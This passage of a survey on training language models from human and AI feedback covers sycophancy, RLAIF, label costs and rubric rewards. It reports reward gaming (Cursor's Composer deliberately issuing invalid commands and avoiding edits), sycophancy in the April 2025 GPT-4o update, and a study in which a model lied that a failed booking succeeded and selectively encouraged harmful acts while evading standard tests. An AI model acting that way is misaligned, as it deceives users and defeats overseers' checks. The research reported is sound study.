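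People also tend to reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched their views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Paid labellers do this too, but they usually judge answers to somebody else's question, while users often judge answers about their own plans or opinions.

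### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

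OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

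User approval then helped the update pass its review. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied on ratings similar to those that had helped train the model, and such a trial is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please people at their own expense. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

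OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. Meta's experiment is more informative because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on the predicted Love reaction. They tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
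|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Training for hearts also made the model more cheerful but less helpful, and it began ending conversations needlessly, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Each round of training used 256 high-end GPUs for one to two days, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours.

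### Where product feedback has worked

The code editor Cursor has had more success. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

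0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of possible follow-up suggestions.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and runs the next update, all within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer bad ones.

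Several of the problems with hearts and thumbs are much smaller with code suggestions. Ignoring a suggestion also counts as a response, so the data don't depend on who chooses to leave a rating. The response comes immediately, from someone who has to work with the code. Acceptance still doesn't prove that the code is correct, and a bug may take weeks to surface. GitHub uses similar signals more cautiously. To choose between finished models, it tracks how often developers accept or hide suggestions from its Copilot assistant.

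Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle of about five hours that uses signals such as whether the model's edits remain in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In a trial on users, edits persisted 2.3% more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.1%. The model also found two loopholes. The training system had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed the second loophole because the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and they fixed both. As tasks get longer,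 users will respond less often, but each response will concern a finished piece of work.

### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Training a model on user approval can go badly when some users reward the wrong things. In a controlled study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs or violence and learned to encourage them, because these users gave high ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do.

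The simulated users were designed to give this kind of feedback, so the study doesn't show how common it is among real people. More troublingly, even when only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated the other 98% properly. This would barely affect an average over all users, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed either. Mixing safety examples into the training, or having another model filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings, but in others the model's harmful behaviour only became subtler.

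### Whose preferences get missed

A minority can also lose out when a laboratory never asks its members. HyPER decides whether to send a prompt to people based on the prompt's content, regardless of whose preferences the answer should reflect. If a language model predicts most people's preferences well but some people's badly, HyPER may still use machine labels for every prompt that looks easy, even for the people whose preferences the model predicts badly.

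Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, using synthetic personas with known preferences. A small language model predicted which of two responses each persona would prefer. The researchers then replaced 20% of the predictions with the true labels, using each selection method to choose which ones. The table shows how accurately the resulting labels represented the personas, averaged over the four main collections. A score of 100 means no prediction error.

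| Comparisons that get a true label | Average persona | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Those the model is surest about | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Random 20% | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Those the model is least sure about | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| Welfare-aware selection | 90.1 | 87.4 |

The second row supports the doubt about the rule that Oh and colleagues tested, which also favours pairs the model is confident about. The more usual approach of asking about the least certain comparisons beat random selection by 1.2 points for the average persona but by only 0.2 for the worst-served tenth. A model can make confident mistakes about the people it serves worst, and selecting uncertain comparisons misses those mistakes.

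Welfare-aware selection instead uses predictions from three other language models to find likely errors. Suppose the small model predicts a 90% chance that a persona prefers the first response, while the other models' predictions average 30%. If that average is right, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57. A prediction of 50% always has a squared error of 0.25, so the confident prediction is the better one to check. The method can also give extra weight to personas whose labels are still poor, and to any group a developer chooses to favour.

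Most of the improvement for badly served personas came from better error detection. The extra weight on poor labels added less than 0.3 points to the worst-served tenth's score when no group had priority. But when Ding and colleagues doubled the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, that tenth received more than a third of the labels and its score rose by 9 to 10 points. The average score and the score of the worst-served tenth both fell.

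The better labels also produced better policies. Training with 20% true labels, under settings that favoured both a chosen group and people who were badly served, recovered 75% to 86% of the average gain in predicting preferences that a full set of true labels would have brought. However, the personas and their preferences were synthetic, and the method depends on the other language models not sharing the first one's errors. If all of them make the same errors about the same people, the estimated error for those people will be low and the method will rarely ask them for labels. A random sample would still include some of them, so it makes sense to reserve part of the labelling budget for one.

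## Preference labels produced by AI models

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model does all the labelling instead of only the easy part. The laboratory pays for the tokens the model reads and writes, which comes to cents or fractions of a cent per label.

### How a model makes a label

The prompt for the labelling model, or judge, usually contains instructions, the user's request, two responses and a closing instruction to choose between them. Some prompts add a few example judgements. The instructions may be a one-sentence question about which response is better, a written principle, or a page of definitions like the guidelines that human annotators receive.

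Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, took the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, instead of having it write out its verdict, and rescaled them to add up to one. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.2, the label is 75% for the first response. Such a soft label holds more information than a bare choice. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits a 75% label best with a score difference of 1.1, whereas a bigger difference always fits a bare choice better, even when the two responses are nearly identical.

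An AI judge's preference can depend on which response comes first. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to Google's PaLM 2 models twice, reversing the order the second time. The smallest model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, for 56% of the pairs. The largest did this for 18%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the summary shown first, while the smaller models favoured the second.

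The usual remedy for position bias is to query the judge with the two responses in both orders and average the results. If the judge gives response A 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%. This doubles the number of queries. When the judge can't distinguish the responses and position alone decides its answer, the average comes out near 50% and the reward model learns only that the two are about equal, which is still better than learning from a confident wrong label. Averaging doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for long answers.

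Judges often do better if they write out their reasoning before choosing. With a detailed prompt and reasoning, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, up from 76% with the basic prompt. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs from the same dataset. However, Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident, so the comparison favours the model.

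A laboratory can also sample several judgements and combine them by averaging or majority vote. The evidence that this helps is mixed. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 samples per pair, agreement with people fell to between 73% and 76%. It fell most when the sampling was most random, and they suspect that random sampling produced worse reasoning.

### From Constitutional AI to RLAIF

Anthropic's researchers introduced the method to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced those labels with 16 short principles. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The training had two stages:

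1. A helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model received them as a multiple-choice question, again with a randomly chosen principle, and its probabilities for the two options became the label. The team then trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

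An AI model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which would have cost about $238,000 at $1.30 each if people had made them. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts. The method also made it cheaper to change the aim of training. When the model became too accusatory, the team rewrote some principles and generated new labels without a new contract for human data.

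Soft labels, which record the judge's probability for each option, worked much better than labels that record only its choice. When the judge reasoned before answering, however, it gave its preferred option a probability close to 100%. Reward models trained on those labels led to extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Long training led to over-optimisation, and the model started adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

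Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the second model, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer responses that explained an objection over ones that dodged the question. The people who made the older labels had no such instruction and had probably rewarded dodging, so the model trained on their labels scored worse partly because it had learned to dodge.

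Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison, first released in 2023. They took existing human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot replies and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 policy. People compared the outputs of the trained policies. The baseline in the table is the policy before reinforcement learning.

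| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF preferred to baseline, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| RLHF preferred to baseline, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. Much of the gain on summaries came from length, since both trained policies wrote summaries about a fifth longer than the baseline's. On a third task, people rated 88% of RLAIF's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

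The AI labels matched this result even though the reward model trained on them was less accurate. It correctly predicted held-out human preferences between summaries 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the model trained on human labels. A simpler labelling prompt raised the reward model's accuracy to 78% but produced a worse policy. People preferred that policy's summaries only 41% of the time. A laboratory that chooses an AI labeller by reward-model accuracy could therefore end up with a worse policy.

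Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06, including labeling the two responses in both orders, and a human label $0.67. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices. The same number of tokens would cost about $0.0006, a hundredth as much, at July 2026 rates for a 32-billion-parameter open model that Banerjee and colleagues used.

### Scoring responses directly

Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no preference labels and no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each response and rates it from 1 to 10. The training code takes the probability of each rating and computes the average:

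score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a judge assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The code then rescales the scores to between −1 and 1.

Scoring responses directly with the judge avoids the problem of a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes, because the judge never learned from the old policy's responses. It also worked better. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, people preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge labelled pairs for a reward model. When people compared the two policies with each other, they chose the directly scored one 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length.

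Direct scoring requires running the judge on every rollout. Labelling the 92,000 summary pairs in both orders takes about 184,000 judgements. The summarisation runs with a reward model made eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, so using the judge to score every response would take about 935,000 judgements. A laboratory can use a very large judge to label pairs once, but direct scoring pushes it towards a small one.

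### Does a stronger labeller explain the gains?

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argued that open-source projects had overestimated the benefit of AI feedback. A typical project fine-tuned its model on demonstrations from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, a much better model. The second stage brought large gains, but nobody had checked whether the project would have done just as well with demonstrations from GPT-4 instead.

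The researchers ran that check on several base models, using DPO for the preference stage. For most models first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, training on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's demonstrations alone did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

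A toy problem with 100 possible responses shows how this can happen. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparisons between the student's own responses can identify the better ones, but hardly any are as good as the teacher's typical responses. Training on these comparisons therefore can't bring the student up to the teacher's level, whereas training it to imitate the teacher's responses does so directly.

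People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a language model has to read both answers to compare them, which can take more computation than writing one. Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback, because human demonstrations are often worse than what people prefer to read. They also thought AI feedback could still work better if the student model's answers were varied enough to include some very good ones.

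Lee and colleagues had already reported a result that this objection can't explain. In their helpful dialogue task with direct scoring, the same model served as both the starting policy and the judge, so no stronger model was involved, yet people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, also removed the judge. They started from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe in which GPT-4o had scored responses to 271,000 prompts for about $10,000, or 3.7 cents a prompt. In their version, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one each answered the prompts, and they always treated the larger model's response as the better one. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter model they trained.

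| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model only) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| 3B over 1.5B, no judge | 63.4 |
| The same 3B and 1.5B responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to train, so the trained model had no strong teacher to imitate. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of pairs.

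Comparisons can evidently teach a model something that imitation can't. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. The model then wrote 81 headings per answer, because it had learned to increase the number of headings and went far beyond either example. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the number to about four. Learning from the difference between answers is useful when they differ in quality but harmful when they differ in formatting.

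*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same contrast in a full open model. Fine-tuning on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered every score, because the Olmo model had already learned from better demonstrations. Training it to prefer those responses over responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model produced strong gains in mathematics and code. So Sharma and colleagues' advice seems right for a project that hasn't yet used the best demonstrations it can get, but comparisons can still improve the model after that.

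The size rule doesn't always work, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If a share p of the larger model's responses has some feature, such as bullet points, and a share q of the smaller model's does, then a rule that looks only at this feature picks the preferred response with accuracy

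1/2 + |p − q| / 2

Suppose each preference pair contains one response from each of two models, and the first model's response is always labeled as better. If 80% of the first model's responses and 30% of the second's contain bullet points, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, matches the label 75% of the time without considering quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models repeats the cue. With many models, one that often uses bullet points will sometimes write the better response and sometimes the worse one, so the cue becomes less useful.

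In tests by Curci and colleagues, training on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also did worse with single pairs. Using responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss in most cases, so some of the gain that seems to come from the judge comes from the variety of the responses. It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues could match judge-ranked data without a judge on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, while Curci and colleagues couldn't on the smaller one.

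Fixed pairs can also pass on other habits. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models agreed with users more sycophantically the more of these pairs they trained on. Results also depend on training settings. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first attempt at training on *Olmo 3*'s pairs made the model less accurate. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a load-balancing mechanism had changed the top-choice sub-network for 54% of tokens. With the mechanism switched off, this fell to 5%, and the preference training then improved the model's responses without harming its reasoning.

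### What the same money buys

Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI labels, so their comparison leaves out the main advantage of AI labels, their lower cost. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label at equal cost. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpful dialogue and on summarisation, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then DPO on the preference pairs. Each model was trained twice at every budget, with different samples.

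The human data came from existing datasets, priced at the $1.30 a sample discussed earlier. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and posts, playing users with randomly assigned personas, and then wrote two candidate replies or summaries for each. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each pair 32 times, with the order randomised, and the majority verdict became the label. The synthetic data cost $0.0102 a sample for dialogue and $0.0194 for summaries.

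| Budget | Human samples | Synthetic dialogue samples | Synthetic summary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They also tested budgets of $200 and $300. A different judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. A model's win rate was the share of its answers that the judge preferred to the reference answers.

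Synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the gain came within the first few hundred dollars on dialogue and the first $100 on summaries. After that, performance levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on dialogue dropped from 88% to 79% when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest watching this share during training, because it takes almost no work to measure and a sharp rise is a reason to run a full evaluation.

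By contrast, at budgets up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best human dialogue dataset, stayed close to their starting performance. At $13,000, this human data beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data for any of the three models. Llama reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

Small amounts of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, with a win rate of 41% before any training. Training on 230 human samples lowered that to 20%, and it took about 6,000 samples, costing $7,800, to get back to 41%. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) had found in *Balancing the Budget* that supervised fine-tuning alone works best when there are fewer than about 1,000 examples. Every human budget up to $1,000 falls in that range, so splitting the samples less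 evenly between the two kinds of training might have helped the human side a little, but it would hardly have closed a gap this large.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human labels as high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels as low in noise and high in bias. This would fit the curves, since more labels average out noise but don't remove bias. However, human labels have biases too, and the synthetic ceiling may be due as much to the small model that wrote all the responses as to the judge.

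### Where the synthetic budget went

Almost all of the synthetic budget went on judging, which cost $1,052.67 of the $1,068.23 spent on dialogue (98.5%) and $2,111.78 of the $2,124.42 spent on summaries (99.4%). Writing the conversations was cheap because a small model wrote each one once. The judge was a larger model and voted 32 times, producing nearly 400 tokens per vote on dialogue pairs.

On average, 92% of the votes on a dialogue pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. Two votes, one in each order, would have cut the price of a sample from $0.0102 to about $0.0008. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test whether labels based on fewer votes train worse models. But their models stopped improving well before spending reached $1,000, so a laboratory would probably gain more by spending the savings on a better judge or a more varied set of models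 to write the responses than on more samples of the same kind.

### Splitting a budget between people and models

The difference in price makes it surprisingly hard to split a budget. For dialogue, a human sample costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so

synthetic samples per human sample = (synthetic dollars / human dollars) × 130

Suppose a laboratory spends 90% of a $1,000 budget on human data. The $900 buys 692 human samples, and the remaining $100 buys about 10,000 synthetic ones at a cent each. The resulting dataset has 14.4 synthetic samples for every human one, making it 94% synthetic. To get equal numbers, the laboratory would have to spend more than 99% of the budget on human data.

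Banerjee and colleagues tested splits from 95/5 to 99/1 at $13,000. On average, mixing human and AI labels did worse than using the better source alone in nearly every case, and sometimes worse than using either alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% with mixed data. Qwen's best dialogue runs with mixed data slightly beat its result with human labels alone, but the average over the two runs did not. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit when they added AI labels to human ones for summarisation.

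These experiments combined human and AI labels without considering which items needed a human label. HyPER, the router described earlier, assigned each item to a human or an AI model, and the resulting mixture did better than human labels alone.

### When human data is the worse source

The weak human dataset mentioned earlier is SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which left every model worse than before training. Its labels come from Reddit, where one comment counts as better than another if it got a higher score despite appearing later. Comments can score well for being funny, visible or suited to the forum, as well as for being helpful. The responses are also forum comments, so a model that imitates them stops sounding like an assistant. In HelpSteer3, by contrast, people compared assistant responses using written guidelines.

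Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean up SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair from each post and requiring the better comment to have more than twice the other's score. These steps did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues had encountered similar trouble with SHP. Once they adjusted for length, neither human nor AI labels clearly improved on the baseline. This suggests that the responses themselves are part of the problem, since new labels did not fix it.

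### How far these prices carry over

The models in the budget comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Banerjee and colleagues tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Larger models or full tuning might produce different results with the same data. Using a stronger model to write the synthetic responses could raise the maximum performance or change the cost of reaching it. The budgets also exclude the cost of training. Training on 98,000 samples takes over a hundred times as much computation as training on 769, if the samples are of similar length.

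The results are less sensitive to the price of human labels, and any price from $1.00 to $1.60 gives the same pattern. Expert labels cost far more, but that doesn't mean a cheap AI judge can replace the expert. Lee and colleagues still recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.

The win rates depend on a language model's judgement, and its instructions may have favoured one side. For summaries, the judge was told to put conciseness ahead of coverage. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries of 92 tokens on average, against 213 for those trained on human data. Length can't fully explain the results, because models trained on the mixed data wrote the shortest summaries of all and still lost.

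The only human check on the win rates is the 100 comparisons mentioned earlier, which two of the paper's authors labelled. The judge agreed with them on 72% and 76% of the dialogue comparisons and on 78% and 66% of the summary comparisons. The two authors agreed with each other about as often, though not very often on summaries.

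## Automatic checks, rubrics and constructed tasks as feedback

Judgements from an AI are cheap, but the laboratory pays for a new one on every response. For some tasks, it can instead pay once for a check that a program applies to any number of responses. The result, such as 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one, is called a verifiable reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, say the current wave of training with verifiable rewards began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and programming problems.

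The price of a judgement now depends on how often the laboratory reuses the check:

cost per graded rollout = cost of building the check / number of rollouts graded + cost of running it once

A program that checks mathematical answers works on every problem with a known answer, so the first term almost disappears over millions of rollouts. But a test suite for a programming task works only on that task, and may grade a few hundred rollouts before the policy has learned what it can from the task.

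Programmers have already written many such tests, because a developer who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the SWE-rebench project collects them. It started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 30,000 public repositories. It filtered these, had a language model write installation instructions for each project, and ran the tests in a container, an isolated copy of the software. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the developer's fix, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. That left 21,336 tasks, from less than 5% of the pull requests. Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each repository by adding bugs to working code and keeping those that break an existing test.

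Most of what people ask a chatbot for has no automatic check. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite an estimate that 56.4% of use is open-ended, such as stories, advice and explanations. Two good cover letters may not share a single sentence, so there is no reference text to match. A program can confirm that a contract contains a termination clause, but not that the clause would protect the client.

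### Scoring an answer with a rubric

For open-ended tasks, a rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. The idea comes from education, where teachers use lists of criteria to mark essays consistently. According to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, researchers used rubrics mainly to evaluate language models until about 2023. They began using rubrics for training after verifiable rewards worked well in mathematics and code but couldn't be used for other tasks.

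A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

rubric reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

Suppose a tenant about to move out asks how to get a deposit back, and the answer recommends photographing the flat, mentions the small claims court and suggests withholding the last month's rent.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
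| Recommends photographing the flat before leaving | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends asking in writing for a list of deductions | 3 | no | 0 |
| Names somewhere to take a dispute | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Suggests withholding rent | −4 | yes | −4 |

The points add up to 3 and the positive weights to 10, so the reward is 0.3. Without the advice about rent, it would be 0.7. The denominator leaves out the negative weight so that an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

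Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, use the same average with positive weights only, and note that yes-or-no criteria produce many ties. Ties are a problem because the usual algorithms learn from differences between several responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4.1 Mini writing the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging, the judge averaged 71.3 on reward-model benchmarks when it used a rubric to compare two responses side by side. When it scored each response separately, it averaged 42.1, worse than the 64.9 it got with no rubric. Jiang and colleagues reduce ties by replacing each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion that the judge considers 90% likely to be met then contributes 0.8 of its weight, and one at 60% contributes 0.2.

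A weighted sum also lets small merits make up for a serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each criterion as essential or additional. A response that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of zero, however well it does on the rest.

### Expert and generated rubrics

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most of the rubrics laboratories used. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese market for training data, describes tasks with 40 or 50 criteria and a few with more than 100. A rubric that took a lawyer three hours to write would cost $1,200 at the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported, the same as 18 of the ten-minute legal comparisons priced earlier. An AI judge can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers to the same question, though it still has to read each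 one.

Criteria that apply to many prompts require less expert time per prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team turned the recurring reasons into four criteria, such as keeping the names and numbers in the question, and checked the judge's scores against expert grades it had set aside. During training, the team combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of how highly the search engine ranked passages containing the answer.

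The combined reward gave the policy more to learn from than a yes-or-no reward. If a policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p and writes G responses, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With a 10% success rate and eight responses per question, all eight fail 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from them. In the experiment, the rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a yes-or-no reward. Retrieval improved by up to 6%. The experts' contribution may explain only part of these results, because the automatic measure was also finer than a yes or no. The training questions were general search queries from a public collection, so the experiment doesn't show how much the criteria would help with financial queries.

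Language models can also write the criteria. Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, had several leading models propose criteria for each question about an image, then merged the proposals into one rubric. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the response's answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge assesses the remaining criteria. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three public datasets, once with these rubrics and once with a check of only the final answer. The table gives averages over 15 benchmarks.

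| Training data | Final answer only | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small, perhaps because the final answers already provided a good reward. Rubrics are more useful when there is no final answer to check.

Jiang and colleagues use human preference labels to train the model that writes the rubrics. The model earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to give a higher score to the response that people preferred. A laboratory can therefore reuse comparisons it has already bought, since the trained model can write criteria for prompts that nobody has labelled. The model may also learn the labels' biases.

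### Rubric Curriculum RL

Motwani and colleagues tried to improve a model's writing without human labels or a stronger judge. Their method relied on judging being easier than writing, for models as well as people. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and used a frozen copy of it as the judge.

For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses. The judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a response's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Training started with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps. Each new criterion carried half the total weight, so with four criteria, the newest counted for 1/2 and the other three for 1/6 each. The team chose 100 steps because, in models trained on one criterion alone, overall story quality peaked at about that point and then fell, while the score on that criterion kept rising.

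Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, not the annotators, compared the trained model with one trained on an ordinary rubric. On the FictionBench benchmark, the model trained with the new method won 73.9% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained with a fixed rubric won 57.5%. Pairwise comparison accounted for most of this difference, since training with it won 69.6% of comparisons even when all the criteria were present from the start.

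The results were different on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, each with its own rubric. Motwani and colleagues condensed these rubrics into 13 general criteria. The table shows how much each kind of training improved the model's score on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed.

| Reward used in training | Full benchmark | Confirmed criteria |
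|---|---|---|
| Fixed general rubric | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each conversation | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, responses scored separately | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, responses compared in pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

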